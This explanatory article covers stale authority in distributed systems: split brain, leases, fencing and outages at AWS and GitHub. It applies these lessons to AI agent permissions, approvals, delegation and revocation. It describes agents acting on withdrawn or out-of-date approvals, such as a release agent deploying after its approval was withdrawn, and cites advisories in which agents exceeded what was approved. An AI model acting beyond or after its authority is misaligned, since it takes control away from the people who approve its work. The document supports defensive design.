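# Stale authority in distributed systems and its lessons for AI agent permissions

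## How a machine comes to act on authority it has lost

Stale authority is permission that its holder still acts on after it has expired, been withdrawn, or passed to another holder. The problem is old in distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work on a shared task by exchanging messages over a network. It has come up again with AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions on someone's behalf, because people often approve an agent's work some time before the agent carries it out.

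### Why a group of machines has a leader

Each computer in a distributed system is a node. Organisations run a service on several nodes partly so that it survives the loss of one. Kleppmann's Cambridge lecture notes, *Distributed Systems* (2021), give the example of restarting one node for an upgrade while the others keep serving users. But when several nodes can change the same data, one can overwrite another's changes. If two nodes each read an account balance of £100 and add a different £10 payment to it, both write back £110 and one payment is lost.

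Many services therefore let only one node, the leader, make certain changes. In a replicated database, the leader puts all updates into a single order and sends them to the other copies in that order. *Managing Critical State*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, describes a broader use, in which the leader coordinates a pool of workers. Programmers can then write the service almost as if it were a simple program on one machine, because only one copy is supposed to be active at a time.

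If the leader crashes, the work that only it may do stops. A human operator can appoint a replacement, but Kleppmann estimates that this takes several minutes at best, so engineers automate the handover. The other nodes expect regular messages from the leader, and if none arrives within a set period, called the timeout, they appoint a successor.

When a leader stops responding, the other machines can't tell whether it has crashed, is running too slowly to answer, or has had a message lost or delayed by the network. A detector that relies on timeouts could be perfect only if the network lost no messages and every delay had a known upper limit. A shorter timeout lets the group replace a crashed leader sooner but makes it more likely to replace one that is still running, and no timeout setting rules out that error.

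### Sixteen seconds with a ten-second lock

Kleppmann (2016) described what can happen next, in a critique of a locking algorithm for the Redis database. The seconds below are added for illustration. Nodes A and B share a file, and before changing it a node must obtain a lock from a lock service. The lock lasts ten seconds, so that a crashed node cannot keep it forever. (Engineers call a grant with a time limit of this kind a lease.)

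| Second | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lock service grants A the lock until second 10. |
| 1 | A reads the file and prepares a new version. |
| 2 | A checks its lock and finds eight seconds left. Before it can write, it freezes for 14 seconds. |
| 10 | A's lock runs out. The service grants a new one to B. |
| 12 | B reads the file, changes it and writes it back. |
| 16 | A resumes at its next instruction and writes its own version over B's. |

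The lock service worked correctly and never had two valid locks outstanding. A also followed its program, which included a check. But at second 16, while B still held the lock, the storage accepted a write from A, whose authority had ended six seconds earlier. Engineers use the term "split brain" when two nodes both act as leader in this way.

Checking the lock immediately before writing does not prevent this failure. A did that, and froze between the check and the write. Another check at second 16 would catch this freeze but miss one that began a moment later. Security engineers call this pattern "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A plainer name is the check-to-use gap, the interval between checking a permission and acting on it, during which the permission can end. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends keeping the gap short where a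 program cannot check and act in one indivisible step, but warns that this does not fix the problem.

A program that writes ten times a second, with one millisecond between checking its authority and writing, spends one percent of its running time in that gap. About one freeze in a hundred will start there. Across a few thousand machines that run all year, such freezes will happen regularly.

### Pauses, partitions, late messages and clocks

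Kleppmann lists ordinary causes for a freeze as long as 14 seconds. Programs in languages such as Java reclaim unused memory from time to time, and some versions of this process, called garbage collection, halt the whole program while they run. Most halts are short, but some have lasted several minutes, and HBase, a widely used database, once had the bug shown in the table. A program can also stall because it needs memory that the operating system has moved to disk, because other programs are occupying the processor, or because somebody accidentally sent it a suspend signal. A frozen program executes nothing, so it cannot track how long it has been stopped. When it resumes, it continues from the same line as though no time had passed, unless its code checks a clock.

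A partition, by contrast, is a network failure that leaves nodes running but unable to reach one another, so the old leader never stops. Kleppmann's lecture notes give an example with three nodes. Node 1 is the leader when the network cuts it off from nodes 2 and 3, which form a majority and elect a new leader. Node 1 doesn't learn of the election because messages from the other two can't reach it, and it may keep answering any client that can still reach it. Real partitions are often less clear-cut. Google warns that what looks like a complete break may be a network that is very slow, drops only some messages, or fails in only one direction. In the last case, a replaced leader's commands could keep arriving while the news of its replacement never reaches it.

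A late message can cause the same damage even when the lock holder has done nothing wrong. Suppose A never freezes and sends its write at second 3, with seven seconds left on the lock. If the network delays the request for 14 seconds, the storage receives it at second 17, when B holds the lock. No check inside A could have prevented this, because A still held the lock when it sent the request. In a well-known incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

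Clock errors can also lead a machine to act on authority it has lost. When authority ends at a set time, the issuer (the service or person that granted it) and the holder may be reading different clocks. Most computer clocks are accurate to within about 50 parts per million. Over a ten-second lock, that is an error of half a millisecond, which hardly matters. Over a day without correction, it is more than four seconds, and two clocks that err in opposite directions could end up almost nine seconds apart. Computers avoid this by correcting their clocks over the network, but the corrections can also cause problems. The standard software corrects errors below 125 milliseconds gradually, but for larger ones, up to 1,000 seconds, it resets the clock in a single jump. If A's clock jumps back by eight seconds while A holds the lock, A will treat a ten-second lock as an eighteen-second one. Programmers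 can avoid these jumps by using a timer that only counts forward, but its readings are meaningless on any other machine.

### Safety and availability

Designers want leadership to be safe, meaning that two leaders never act at once, and available, meaning that there is always a leader. During a partition they cannot fully have both. If node 1 stops as soon as it loses contact, and nodes 2 and 3 wait until they can be certain that it has stopped, the data stays consistent but customers have to wait. If both sides carry on, customers get answers but the copies of the data diverge. Google describes one database that prioritized safety. When a primary copy could not determine the health of its backup, it took itself out of service and alerted engineers. This put no data at risk, but the alerts tended to come when engineers were already busy with a larger network failure.

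Consensus algorithms, the procedures by which a majority of nodes agree on a decision, also favour safety. The best-known ones use clocks only to judge when to try a new election, so bad timing can stall them but cannot lead them to a wrong decision. They guarantee at most one leader per epoch, a number that rises with each election, but they cannot prevent a leader from an earlier epoch from running at the same time. The old leader can no longer get a majority to confirm its decisions, but it can still write a file directly to an outside store, because that write does not require a vote. In *Leader Election*, a conference talk, the Google engineer Medworth (2025) warned that a reliable service needs more than a proven consensus algorithm, and illustrated the point with a serious outage of a service whose operators thought it was doing everything right.

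### Agents as holders of authority

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then picks a tool. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before picking again.

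In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns were getting longer, though. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic noted that systems of several agents were already running for hours. By November 2026, *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a guide for programmers, covered agents whose tasks take days or weeks and included the heading "The world moves on while you wait".

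An agent's authority takes several forms. An access token is data that a service issues and the agent attaches to its requests. Anyone who presents the token gets the access it grants until it expires or someone revokes it. An approval is a recorded consent to an action, usually from a person. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Newer users do so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 percent. In delegation, one agent hands work to another, along with some of the authority to do it.

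*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record that ties together who may act, what action they may take on what resource, for how long, and under which approval or delegation. Any of these can become invalid partway through a task. An approver can change their mind, or a user can cancel an agent while the helper it delegated a job to keeps working.

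An agent can act on outdated information even if it never freezes. The model works from the text in its context window, which it reads at each step, and an approval recorded there at nine o'clock looks the same at half past. Meiklejohn (2026), a distributed-systems researcher, was building an app with several copies of Claude Code. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, he reported seeing context windows fill up with outdated information because nobody had told the agent of a change. Two of the copies each created a database change numbered 267, and the second silently overwrote the first, much as A overwrote B. He was unsure how many of his field's remedies would work for agents.

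*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the check-to-use gap in agents. It used a benchmark of 66 tasks to test for cases where an agent checks a file or a service's reply, which then changes before the agent uses it. Three countermeasures together cut the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12 percent to 8. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites later work that found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action. These studies cover data that goes out of date, but an agent's permission can also go out of date while the data stays the same.

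### The release agent

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a simple case, presented here with times added for illustration. At 09:00 a manager approves a release agent's request to deploy version 7 of a program to the company's live servers. The agent runs its tests and packages the files. At 09:20 the manager withdraws the approval. At 09:30 the agent sends its request, and the deployment service installs version 7 and reports success.

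The service may well have checked the request, but version 7, its target servers and its specification were all unchanged. Only the approval had changed, and that was recorded in a different system. If the agent's access token came from a third system, the token still worked. The deployment service's last chance to withhold the release, its commit point, was at 09:30, but its procedure did not include checking the approval then.

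This error is harder to notice than the one in the two-node case, where B's missing change would eventually have shown up as a fault in the file. No other process is competing with the release agent, so there is no lost change to expose the error. The deployment looks like a success to everyone except the manager, who has reason to think the matter closed.

Problems of this kind have appeared in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, an agent with approval to deploy version 7 exceeds its authority if it deploys version 8, even if the approval is still current.

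Engineers can prevent the 09:30 deployment in four ways. First, they can make authority expire. A fifteen-minute approval would have ended at 09:15 without any action from the manager, although A's lock also expired on time and A still wrote. Second, they can make the resource check authority before accepting a request. The deployment service can look up the approval before installing anything, and the storage can reject A's write if its number, called a fencing token, is lower than one already accepted from B. Third, they can stop the holder, by killing the agent's process at 09:20 or cutting A's power before B takes over. Fourth, they can rely on the holder to notice, which means trusting the agent to reread its approval at 09:29 and leave version 7 where it is.

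## Outages caused by machines acting on old authority

On the night of 19 October 2025, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed in much the same way as node A. It checked that its instructions were current, was delayed, and then overwrote newer instructions with them. Customers using AWS's Northern Virginia region had problems for the next fourteen and a half hours. AWS and GitHub have published detailed accounts of outages in which a machine acted on old authority, including what their safeguards did and why they were not enough.

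### DynamoDB, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service used by AWS's customers and by many of AWS's own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the network addresses of machines. Those machines change as AWS adds capacity or works around broken hardware, so software keeps the DNS records current. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of that software. The DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic at each endpoint (a name programs use to reach the service). The DNS Enactor takes the latest plan and applies it to one endpoint after another. AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one failed.

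The Enactors had no leader, and any of them could update any endpoint. AWS relied on two safeguards to make this harmless. Each update was all-or-nothing, so two Enactors working on the same endpoint could not leave it with a mixture of two plans. Each Enactor also checked once, before it started applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the previous one.

Shortly before midnight Pacific time, events ran in this order:

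1. One Enactor checked its plan and started work. It met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor picked one up and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up process, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
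5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, and with it every address at that endpoint.

The slow Enactor's authority to apply its plan ended when the fast one applied a newer plan. Its check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time of the write. The clean-up was also flawed because it selected plans by age. Old plans are normally unused, but this one had just gone live. The overwrite alone would have left DynamoDB with an outdated list of machines, some of which would probably still have worked, but the deletion left the list empty.

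The deletion also left the system in a state where none of the three Enactors could apply any plan, so engineers had to intervene manually. They traced the fault to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

### The leases run out

The longest part of the disruption came from authority that expired unintentionally. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, runs them on physical ones. A management system holds a lease on each physical server and must complete a status check with it every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks depended on DynamoDB and began failing at 11:48 p.m., so the leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours. Virtual servers that were already running carried on normally, but EC2 does not start new ones on a physical server without a current lease, so customers who asked for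 more capacity got errors.

When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the management system, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every physical server had a lease again.

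New virtual servers could now start, but the system that sends out their network settings had its own backlog, so some had no working connections. Machines that were only waiting for their settings failed automatic health checks, so the software repeatedly took healthy capacity out of service and put it back when the next check passed, until engineers switched off part of that automation at 9:36 a.m. EC2 returned to normal at 1:50 p.m., nearly eleven and a half hours after DynamoDB's records came back.

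Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, took longer still to recover. Credentials on some of its machines expired without being refreshed, so its software tried to replace the machines, but it couldn't while EC2 was unable to start new ones. AWS finished restoring the affected clusters at 4:05 the following morning.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against applying a wrong plan. For EC2, it promised to test the lease recovery process and to improve how it limits incoming work when queues grow long.

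### GitHub's 43-second partition, October 2018

In 2018 GitHub, which hosts software projects, stored project metadata, such as issues and proposed changes, in groups of MySQL databases. Each group had one primary copy that accepted writes. A program called Orchestrator, which ran at several sites and used the Raft consensus algorithm, chose the primary.

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an outage that began at 22:52 UTC, when routine work to replace failing optical equipment cut the main East Coast data centre off from the company's network hub for 43 seconds. The Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority and began promoting West Coast databases to primary. When the link returned, GitHub's applications immediately started writing to the new primaries. But the East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of writes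 that never reached the West Coast. Each side now held data that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back.

The East Coast primaries held the old authority. The vote to replace them went correctly, and Orchestrator acted as configured. But the databases took no part in the vote, and GitHub's account includes no step that stopped the East Coast primaries before the West Coast ones took over. Some of the stranded writes may not have involved stale authority. A primary that copies its writes to other servers shortly after accepting them can be cut off before it has copied them all, and it was still the rightful leader when it accepted those writes. GitHub did not separate these from writes accepted under stale authority.

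Little data was stranded, with 954 such writes on one of the busiest clusters, but the repair took 24 hours and 11 minutes. By the time the engineers understood the problem, the West Coast databases had taken more than half an hour of new writes, and the engineers decided to keep that data even though it meant a longer outage. East Coast applications ran too slowly with their databases across the country, so the engineers had to restore several terabytes from backups in the East and let those copies catch up before moving the primaries back.

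To protect the data during the repair, GitHub had also paused webhooks, the automatic notifications it sends to other companies' software. More than five million accumulated, and when processing resumed, the system dropped about 200,000 of them because they had exceeded an internal time limit, which engineers then extended. GitHub said no user data was ultimately lost, though it was still reconciling some writes by hand. GitHub also changed Orchestrator's settings to stop it from promoting a primary in another region.

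### Paired servers that shut each other down, December 2012

GitHub's file servers had a safeguard against this danger. They ran in pairs, with one active server and one standby that kept a copy of its files. Before taking over, the standby shut off the active server's power, a technique engineers call STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". GitHub's *A Note on the Recent Outages* (2010) describes an earlier failure of this safeguard, in which a file server stopped responding under heavy load, the standby didn't shut it off quickly enough, and the pair ended up in split brain.

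The failure in GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) was far more widespread. It started in the network switches, which also worked in pairs. The network vendor stopped a program on one switch to collect diagnostic data. The second switch received no messages from the first for five seconds, but the links between them still looked active. If the links had gone down, the second switch would have treated the first as dead and taken over smoothly. Because they were up, it treated the first as still running in a bad state and fell back to working on its own. This forced the network to rebuild its connections, which blocked most traffic between servers for about a minute and a half.

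GitHub had put the two servers of each pair in different racks, so when the network froze, many pairs lost contact. Servers that lost contact with their partners sent them power-off commands and tried to take over, but the network failed to deliver some of those commands. When it recovered, both servers in a number of pairs tried to run as the active one. Each tried to shut the other down first, and in many pairs both servers shut down.

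GitHub reported no corrupted files, so the fencing may have protected the data even though it took the service down. Recovery was slow because the server that had been active before the failure held the latest files and had to come back as the active one. The central logs usually showed which server that was. When they did not, engineers started one machine without its file service and read its local logs. The site stayed in maintenance mode for over five hours.

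The power-off commands were unreliable because they travelled over the network whose failure had prompted them. GitHub acknowledged that the paired servers' dependence on the network had been a known problem for some time. From then on, it would suspend automatic failover before making even minor changes to its switches.

### Split brain in 2026

These failures still occur. Dribl, a small online service, described one in its February 2026 report *Database Cluster*. A misconfigured backup process had removed a node from the cluster, leaving an even number of nodes. The cluster split into two groups that both acted as primary, and the service had intermittent outages, though Dribl confirmed that no data was permanently lost.

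A staged failure from July 2026 shows more precisely what such a split can do to data. In *Reproducing split brain on CloudNativePG*, Sivko (2026), who works for Coroot, a company that sells monitoring tools, tested software that runs PostgreSQL databases and automatically replaces a failed primary. Using the default settings, his team cut the primary off from its two replicas and from the software that manages them, but left it connected to the client programs. A separate database outside the cluster recorded every write that the cluster confirmed to a client.

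After 34 seconds the primary failed a health check designed for this situation, and a shutdown order was sent. Four seconds later the management software promoted a replacement. But the default shutdown gives connected clients up to 180 seconds to finish, and these clients, like many real applications, never disconnected. The old primary kept confirming writes for 177 seconds after the promotion. For 99 of those seconds the new primary also confirmed writes, because the team had restarted one client, which then connected to the new primary.

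When the network recovered, a repair tool kept the new primary's version of the data and discarded the old primary's. The clients had received confirmation of 1,472 writes since the split. Of these, 619 were intact and 291 were lost. The IDs of the other 562 now belonged to other people's records, so a link that a user had shared to her own post might open a stranger's. The cluster showed a healthy status and logged no errors. Sivko would not have known which writes were affected without the outside record.

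His team then changed two settings, so that the old primary disconnected its clients immediately and the software waited 30 seconds before promoting a successor. This removed the overlap, but 21 writes were still lost and 109 numbers went to other records. Before it had a successor, the old primary had spent 34 seconds confirming writes that its replicas never received, so even a perfectly timed handover could not have saved them.

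### A study of 136 failures

The best-known systematic study of the problem, *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri et al., 2018), covers 136 failures from 25 widely used systems, including MongoDB, Redis and Kafka. Of these, 88 came from developers' public bug trackers and 16 from Jepsen, a project that tests distributed databases. The researchers found the other 32 by testing seven systems themselves.

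The researchers searched bug trackers for terms such as "network partition" and "split-brain", keeping tickets from 2011 onwards that were not marked as minor or trivial. They excluded any failure that a simple crash could have caused. In every remaining case, nodes on both sides of the partition were still running.

Twenty-one percent of the failures did damage that lasted after the network had recovered. In RabbitMQ, a messaging system, a new node that couldn't reach the others would form its own cluster and stay separate permanently. Ninety percent of the failures gave the client no error or warning. The researchers classed about 80 percent as catastrophic, meaning the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, although their count by system (104 of 136) comes to 76 percent.

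Leader election was involved in 40 percent of the cases, more than any other mechanism. In 57 percent of those election failures, or about 31 of the 136 cases, two machines acted as leader at the same time. This surprised the researchers, because 15 of the systems chose leaders by majority vote to cope with partitions. In some of these systems, the isolated leader could no longer change data but still answered read requests from its outdated copy. Telling the old leader that it has been replaced may not be enough either. In one RabbitMQ bug, a leader that was told it was now a follower started its follower work without stopping its leader work, and the whole system hung.

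Some designers try to prevent harm by letting clients reach only one side of a network partition. That would not have prevented 64 percent of these failures, which could happen with clients on only one side or with no clients at all.

These percentages describe serious bugs in software from 2011 to 2018, and many of the tickets came with a patch. An operator can't use them to estimate how often a partition will cause an outage.

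### One late worker or two leaders

AWS designed DynamoDB's three Enactors to work at once without a leader, so the DynamoDB outage involved no split brain. The outage depended on the order of the plans, which electing a better leader would not have settled. Alquraan and colleagues found a similar case in MapReduce, a system for processing large data sets. The program coordinating a job lost contact with the resource manager but could still reach the machines doing the work. The manager treated the coordinating program as failed and started another, and the client received two results for one job.

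A late worker can cause trouble even when its assignment is no longer valid anywhere. On 6 August 2026, GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for programmers, had an outage of almost eleven hours. GitHub (2026) explained that a shortage of capacity caused the outage and a bug slowed the recovery. The machines that run the jobs received some jobs that had already been revoked and kept retrying them instead of picking up valid work.

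When two leaders both accept writes, the damage grows until one of them stops, and someone then has to choose between two versions of the data. GitHub faced that choice in 2018 after a partition of less than a minute. A late worker may do its damage with a single write, but it doesn't leave a second version of the data to reconcile. After AWS's engineers found the empty record, they had to restore the right addresses, and the leases caused much of the delay after that.

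In each case the old holder of authority (the slow Enactor, the East Coast databases, Sivko's isolated primary) was doing its normal job. The software had chosen a successor or a newer plan without difficulty, but it failed to make sure that the old holder had stopped or that its writes would no longer take effect.

The operators first responded mostly by restricting automation. AWS switched off its DNS software. GitHub suspended failover during network changes in 2012 and barred one kind of promotion in 2018. These restrictions make a false handover less likely, but recovery from a real failure may then have to wait for a person.

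Systems can also end up with no leader at all. On 5 March 2026, an automatic failover at GitHub left a Redis cluster with no primary that could accept writes, and Actions jobs failed. Two months later, a cooling failure at AWS took out three of the five nodes that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase used to match trades (InfoQ, 2026). The remaining two could not form a majority, so trading stopped.

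## The case for expiry: leases

To revoke authority, an issuer has to get a message to either the holder or whoever accepts the holder's requests. That message is most likely to fail when the issuer needs it most, because issuers often replace a holder after losing contact with it. If the authority has an end time, the issuer can wait for it to expire without sending a message. This works whether the holder has crashed or been cut off by a network partition.

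The Andrew file system of the 1980s instead had its server send each workstation a message when a file the workstation had copied changed. Until that message arrived, the workstation could use its copy. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it allowed the change anyway, and the workstation might keep using the old version. The designers limited the problem by having workstations check in every ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, argued that a time limit of a few seconds on each copy would have avoided this.

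### Grant, renewal and expiry

Gray and Cheriton defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. In their system, the holders were workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. Suppose a workstation runs the typesetting program LaTeX. The server sends the program file with a ten-second lease, and during that time it won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the user runs LaTeX again five seconds later, the workstation can use its copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it must renew the lease before using the copy again, and the server sends a new version if the file has changed.

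When someone installs a new version of LaTeX, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and each one that approves discards its copy. If the server can't reach a leaseholder, it waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change. An unreachable workstation delays everyone else by ten seconds at most. A server that crashes and loses its record of leases can also recover by waiting. It only needs to have saved the longest term it ever granted, and to hold back all changes for that long after restarting.

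Gray and Cheriton also described a way to withdraw permission by not renewing it. For commands that every workstation used, the server could regularly broadcast a lease extension covering a whole directory. To change one file, it would leave that file out of the next broadcast and wait for the existing leases on it to expire. It wouldn't need to contact the holders or even keep a list of them.

### Why the holder must stop early

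The issuer starts counting when it grants the lease, but the holder learns of the grant later. Suppose the issuer takes one millisecond to send its reply, the network takes 50 to carry it, and the holder takes one more to process it. If the holder then counts a full ten seconds, it will stop 52 milliseconds too late. A slow clock could delay it further. Gray and Cheriton's formula subtracts both:

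holder's term = issuer's term − (travel time + 2 × processing time) − allowance for clock error

With an allowance of 100 milliseconds, the holder's term is 10 − 0.052 − 0.100 = 9.848 seconds. A holder that skipped the subtraction could act for up to 152 milliseconds after the issuer gave the authority to someone else. If the result is negative, the term is zero. A lease of 100 milliseconds on this network would be worse than no lease, because writers would have to wait for it but the holder could never use it.

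The formula uses average delays because Gray and Cheriton were estimating performance. A holder usually can't tell how long a particular reply took to arrive, but it can count from the moment it sent its request, since the issuer can't have granted the lease before then. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) applies this rule to machines that run AI agents on supercomputers. Each machine takes the time it sent its request, adds the length of the lease and subtracts a safety margin, using a timer that only counts forward. If it asks at second 100 for a ten-second lease, with a margin of 0.1 seconds, it stops relying on the lease at second 109.9, whether the reply took 50 milliseconds or five seconds.

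Clock errors are dangerous only when the holder's clock runs slow or the issuer's runs fast, because the holder then keeps acting after the issuer has moved on. The opposite errors just waste part of the lease. Brooker explains this in *Ice Cream and Distributed Systems* with a story about his parents, who let him have one bowl of ice cream a week. On a given day, only his mother could grant it for eight hours, and after that his father could decide. His father's watch ran fast, so for a short time both parents believed they were in charge, and Brooker got two bowls. His father should have waited longer, by as much as the watches could differ.

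That amount grows with the length of the lease. At the usual drift of computer clocks, it could be one millisecond for a ten-second lease but almost three seconds for an eight-hour one. If the issuer specifies an end time instead of a duration, any existing difference between the clocks adds to that amount.

### Short terms and long ones

A shorter lease lets the system recover sooner from a lost holder but requires more renewal messages. Gray and Cheriton measured a workstation that read files 0.864 times per second while recompiling a program. Without leases, it would have to contact the server at every read. With a lease of *t* seconds, one check covers the first read and, on average, 0.864*t* more, so the traffic falls to 1 / (1 + 0.864*t*) of its level without leases.

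| Lease term | Checking traffic compared with no lease | Longest wait for an unreachable holder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 37% | 2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 30 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 2% | 60 seconds |

A ten-second lease achieves most of the saving. These checks made up 30 percent of the server's traffic, and a ten-second lease cut total traffic by 27 percent, to only 4.5 percent more than with a lease that never expired. For a slower network with a 100-millisecond round trip, Gray and Cheriton calculated that responses would be 10.1 percent slower with a ten-second lease than with a permanent one, and 3.6 percent slower with a 30-second lease. They had measurements from only one workstation and estimated the effects of sharing files among several.

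Short terms also make healthy holders depend on the renewal service, as AWS found when EC2's leases lapsed during the DynamoDB outage.

### Leases at Google

Google's Chubby is a lock service that other programs use to choose a leader. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how a program keeps its locks through a session, which is itself a lease that Chubby's master server may extend but never shorten. The program sends a renewal request, and the master holds it until the current lease has almost run out, then replies with an extension, 12 seconds by default. The program immediately sends the next request.

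The program keeps its own cautious estimate of when the lease ends, allowing for the reply's travel time and for differences in clock speed. If that time passes without a reply, the program can't determine whether it still has a session. Burrows calls this state "jeopardy". The Chubby software inside the program discards its stored data, blocks further calls to Chubby and warns the application so that it can pause. It then waits for a 45-second grace period. If contact resumes in that time, the application continues after what looked like a delay. Otherwise the session is over and its calls fail.

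The grace period mainly helps when Chubby is electing a new master. Two elections took four and six seconds, but some took as long as 30, and without the grace period healthy programs would have lost their locks each time. The new master assumes that every session has the longest lease the old master might have granted, so it never ends a session early.

Spanner, Google's global database, uses leases to keep successive leaders from overlapping. A leader needs votes from a majority of its group's replicas, and each vote is a ten-second lease. Any two majorities share at least one replica, so leaders can't overlap if every replica waits to vote again until the old leader has stopped relying on its vote. To guarantee this, Spanner accounts for clock error. Its clock returns a range that contains the true time, and GPS receivers and atomic clocks usually keep the error to between one and seven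 milliseconds either way.

Suppose the error is four milliseconds. The leader requests a vote when its clock gives a range of 100.000 to 100.008 seconds. It counts its lease from the earliest time in the range, so it will stop once second 110.000 might have arrived. The request reaches a replica 20 milliseconds later, when the replica's clock gives a range of 100.020 to 100.028. The replica counts from the latest time, so it won't vote for anyone else until 110.028 has definitely passed. This leaves at least 28 milliseconds with no leader. According to lecture notes from Stanford, Spanner needs more than a limit on clock drift because its leaders must also choose transaction timestamps from within their leases.

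To measure how long this delays recovery, Google killed all the servers in the zone that held the leaders. Reads dropped almost to zero, and about ten seconds passed before the dead leaders' leases had run out and every group had a leader again. When Google let the leaders hand over before the shutdown, throughput fell by only 3 or 4 percent. The lease set the maximum wait, which leaders could shorten if they could still communicate.

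### When the holder doesn't look at the clock

A lease of this kind stops only a holder that checks a reliable clock immediately before acting. Spanner's clocks are reliable enough, since Google found that faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks. But an atomic clock wouldn't have helped node A, which froze after checking its lock, and it can't stop a request sent before the lease expires from arriving afterward.

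When a lock holder disappears, Chubby can reduce the risk from late requests by keeping the lock unavailable for up to another minute, which gives those requests time to arrive. Burrows called this protection imperfect, and it wouldn't have covered the 90-second delay on GitHub's network.

Gray and Cheriton's system was less exposed because the server that granted the leases also made the writes. It could delay each write until the leases had ended, and a workstation that froze at the wrong moment would at worst read an old copy. Node A, by contrast, wrote to a separate storage system that didn't check the lock.

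Agents often have better protection than node A had, because the service that receives an access token normally checks its expiry date. An agent that resumes with an expired token gets an error. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes an earlier check, in which a separate component holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs a request only if the agent's mandate is still current.

Even so, a token's expiry may not stop work the token has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a token that was used to create another token, and one that started a job that never checks it again. An expiry time is also only a guess at when authority should end. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including a finished task, a cancelled workflow and a change of model. An issuer can't predict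 when most of these will happen. If the token outlives the task, the agent keeps access it no longer needs, and if the token expires first, the agent has to stop partway through.

### Permissions that end with their source

An end time on an agent's authority is of little use if the helpers it has delegated work to can keep acting after that time. Several designs therefore require a helper's authority to end no later than the agent's. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, a delegation with a later expiry than its parent's fails a cryptographic check. Short-lived helpers get tokens that typically last minutes.

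Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sets a similar rule that a delegate's permission can't have a longer duration than its delegator's. But a permission with the same duration can still end later if it starts later. If an orchestrator (an agent that directs others) receives 60 minutes at 14:00 and gives a helper 60 minutes at 14:30, the helper's permission lasts until 15:30, half an hour after the orchestrator's ends. Tallam's procedure prevents this by checking the whole chain at every request. It removes expired permissions from each link and allows only what every link still holds, so the helper loses access at 15:00.

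Tallam also requires every permission to have an end time. An agent that needs authority for weeks must have it renewed at intervals, and each renewal goes into the audit record. Tallam built the core of the system and found that delegation did not widen a permission in any trial. Tallam has not yet tested the full design on a benchmark with live agents.

An agent that runs every night may have nobody awake to approve its work. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose AgentBound, which splits the agent's permission in two. The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent, the most it may do, its schedule and a final end date. The agent can't act on this delegation directly. At the start of each run, the system uses it to create a short-lived task delegation, which also refers to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the owner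 tightens the rules on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's run follows the new ones without a fresh approval.

Kaul and colleagues have published a plan for testing AgentBound but no results. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, already uses a similar arrangement. As *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025) explains, scripts that submit jobs unattended need long-lived credentials. Fermilab keeps these in a central service rather than on the scripts' many machines, and the service supplies those machines with tokens and renews them. But automatic renewal can make a short lease permanent, because the service will go on renewing tokens for a script that no one needs until someone ends the standing permission. AgentBound's final end date would force someone to reconsider whether a permission is still needed.

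### Credentials that need a heartbeat

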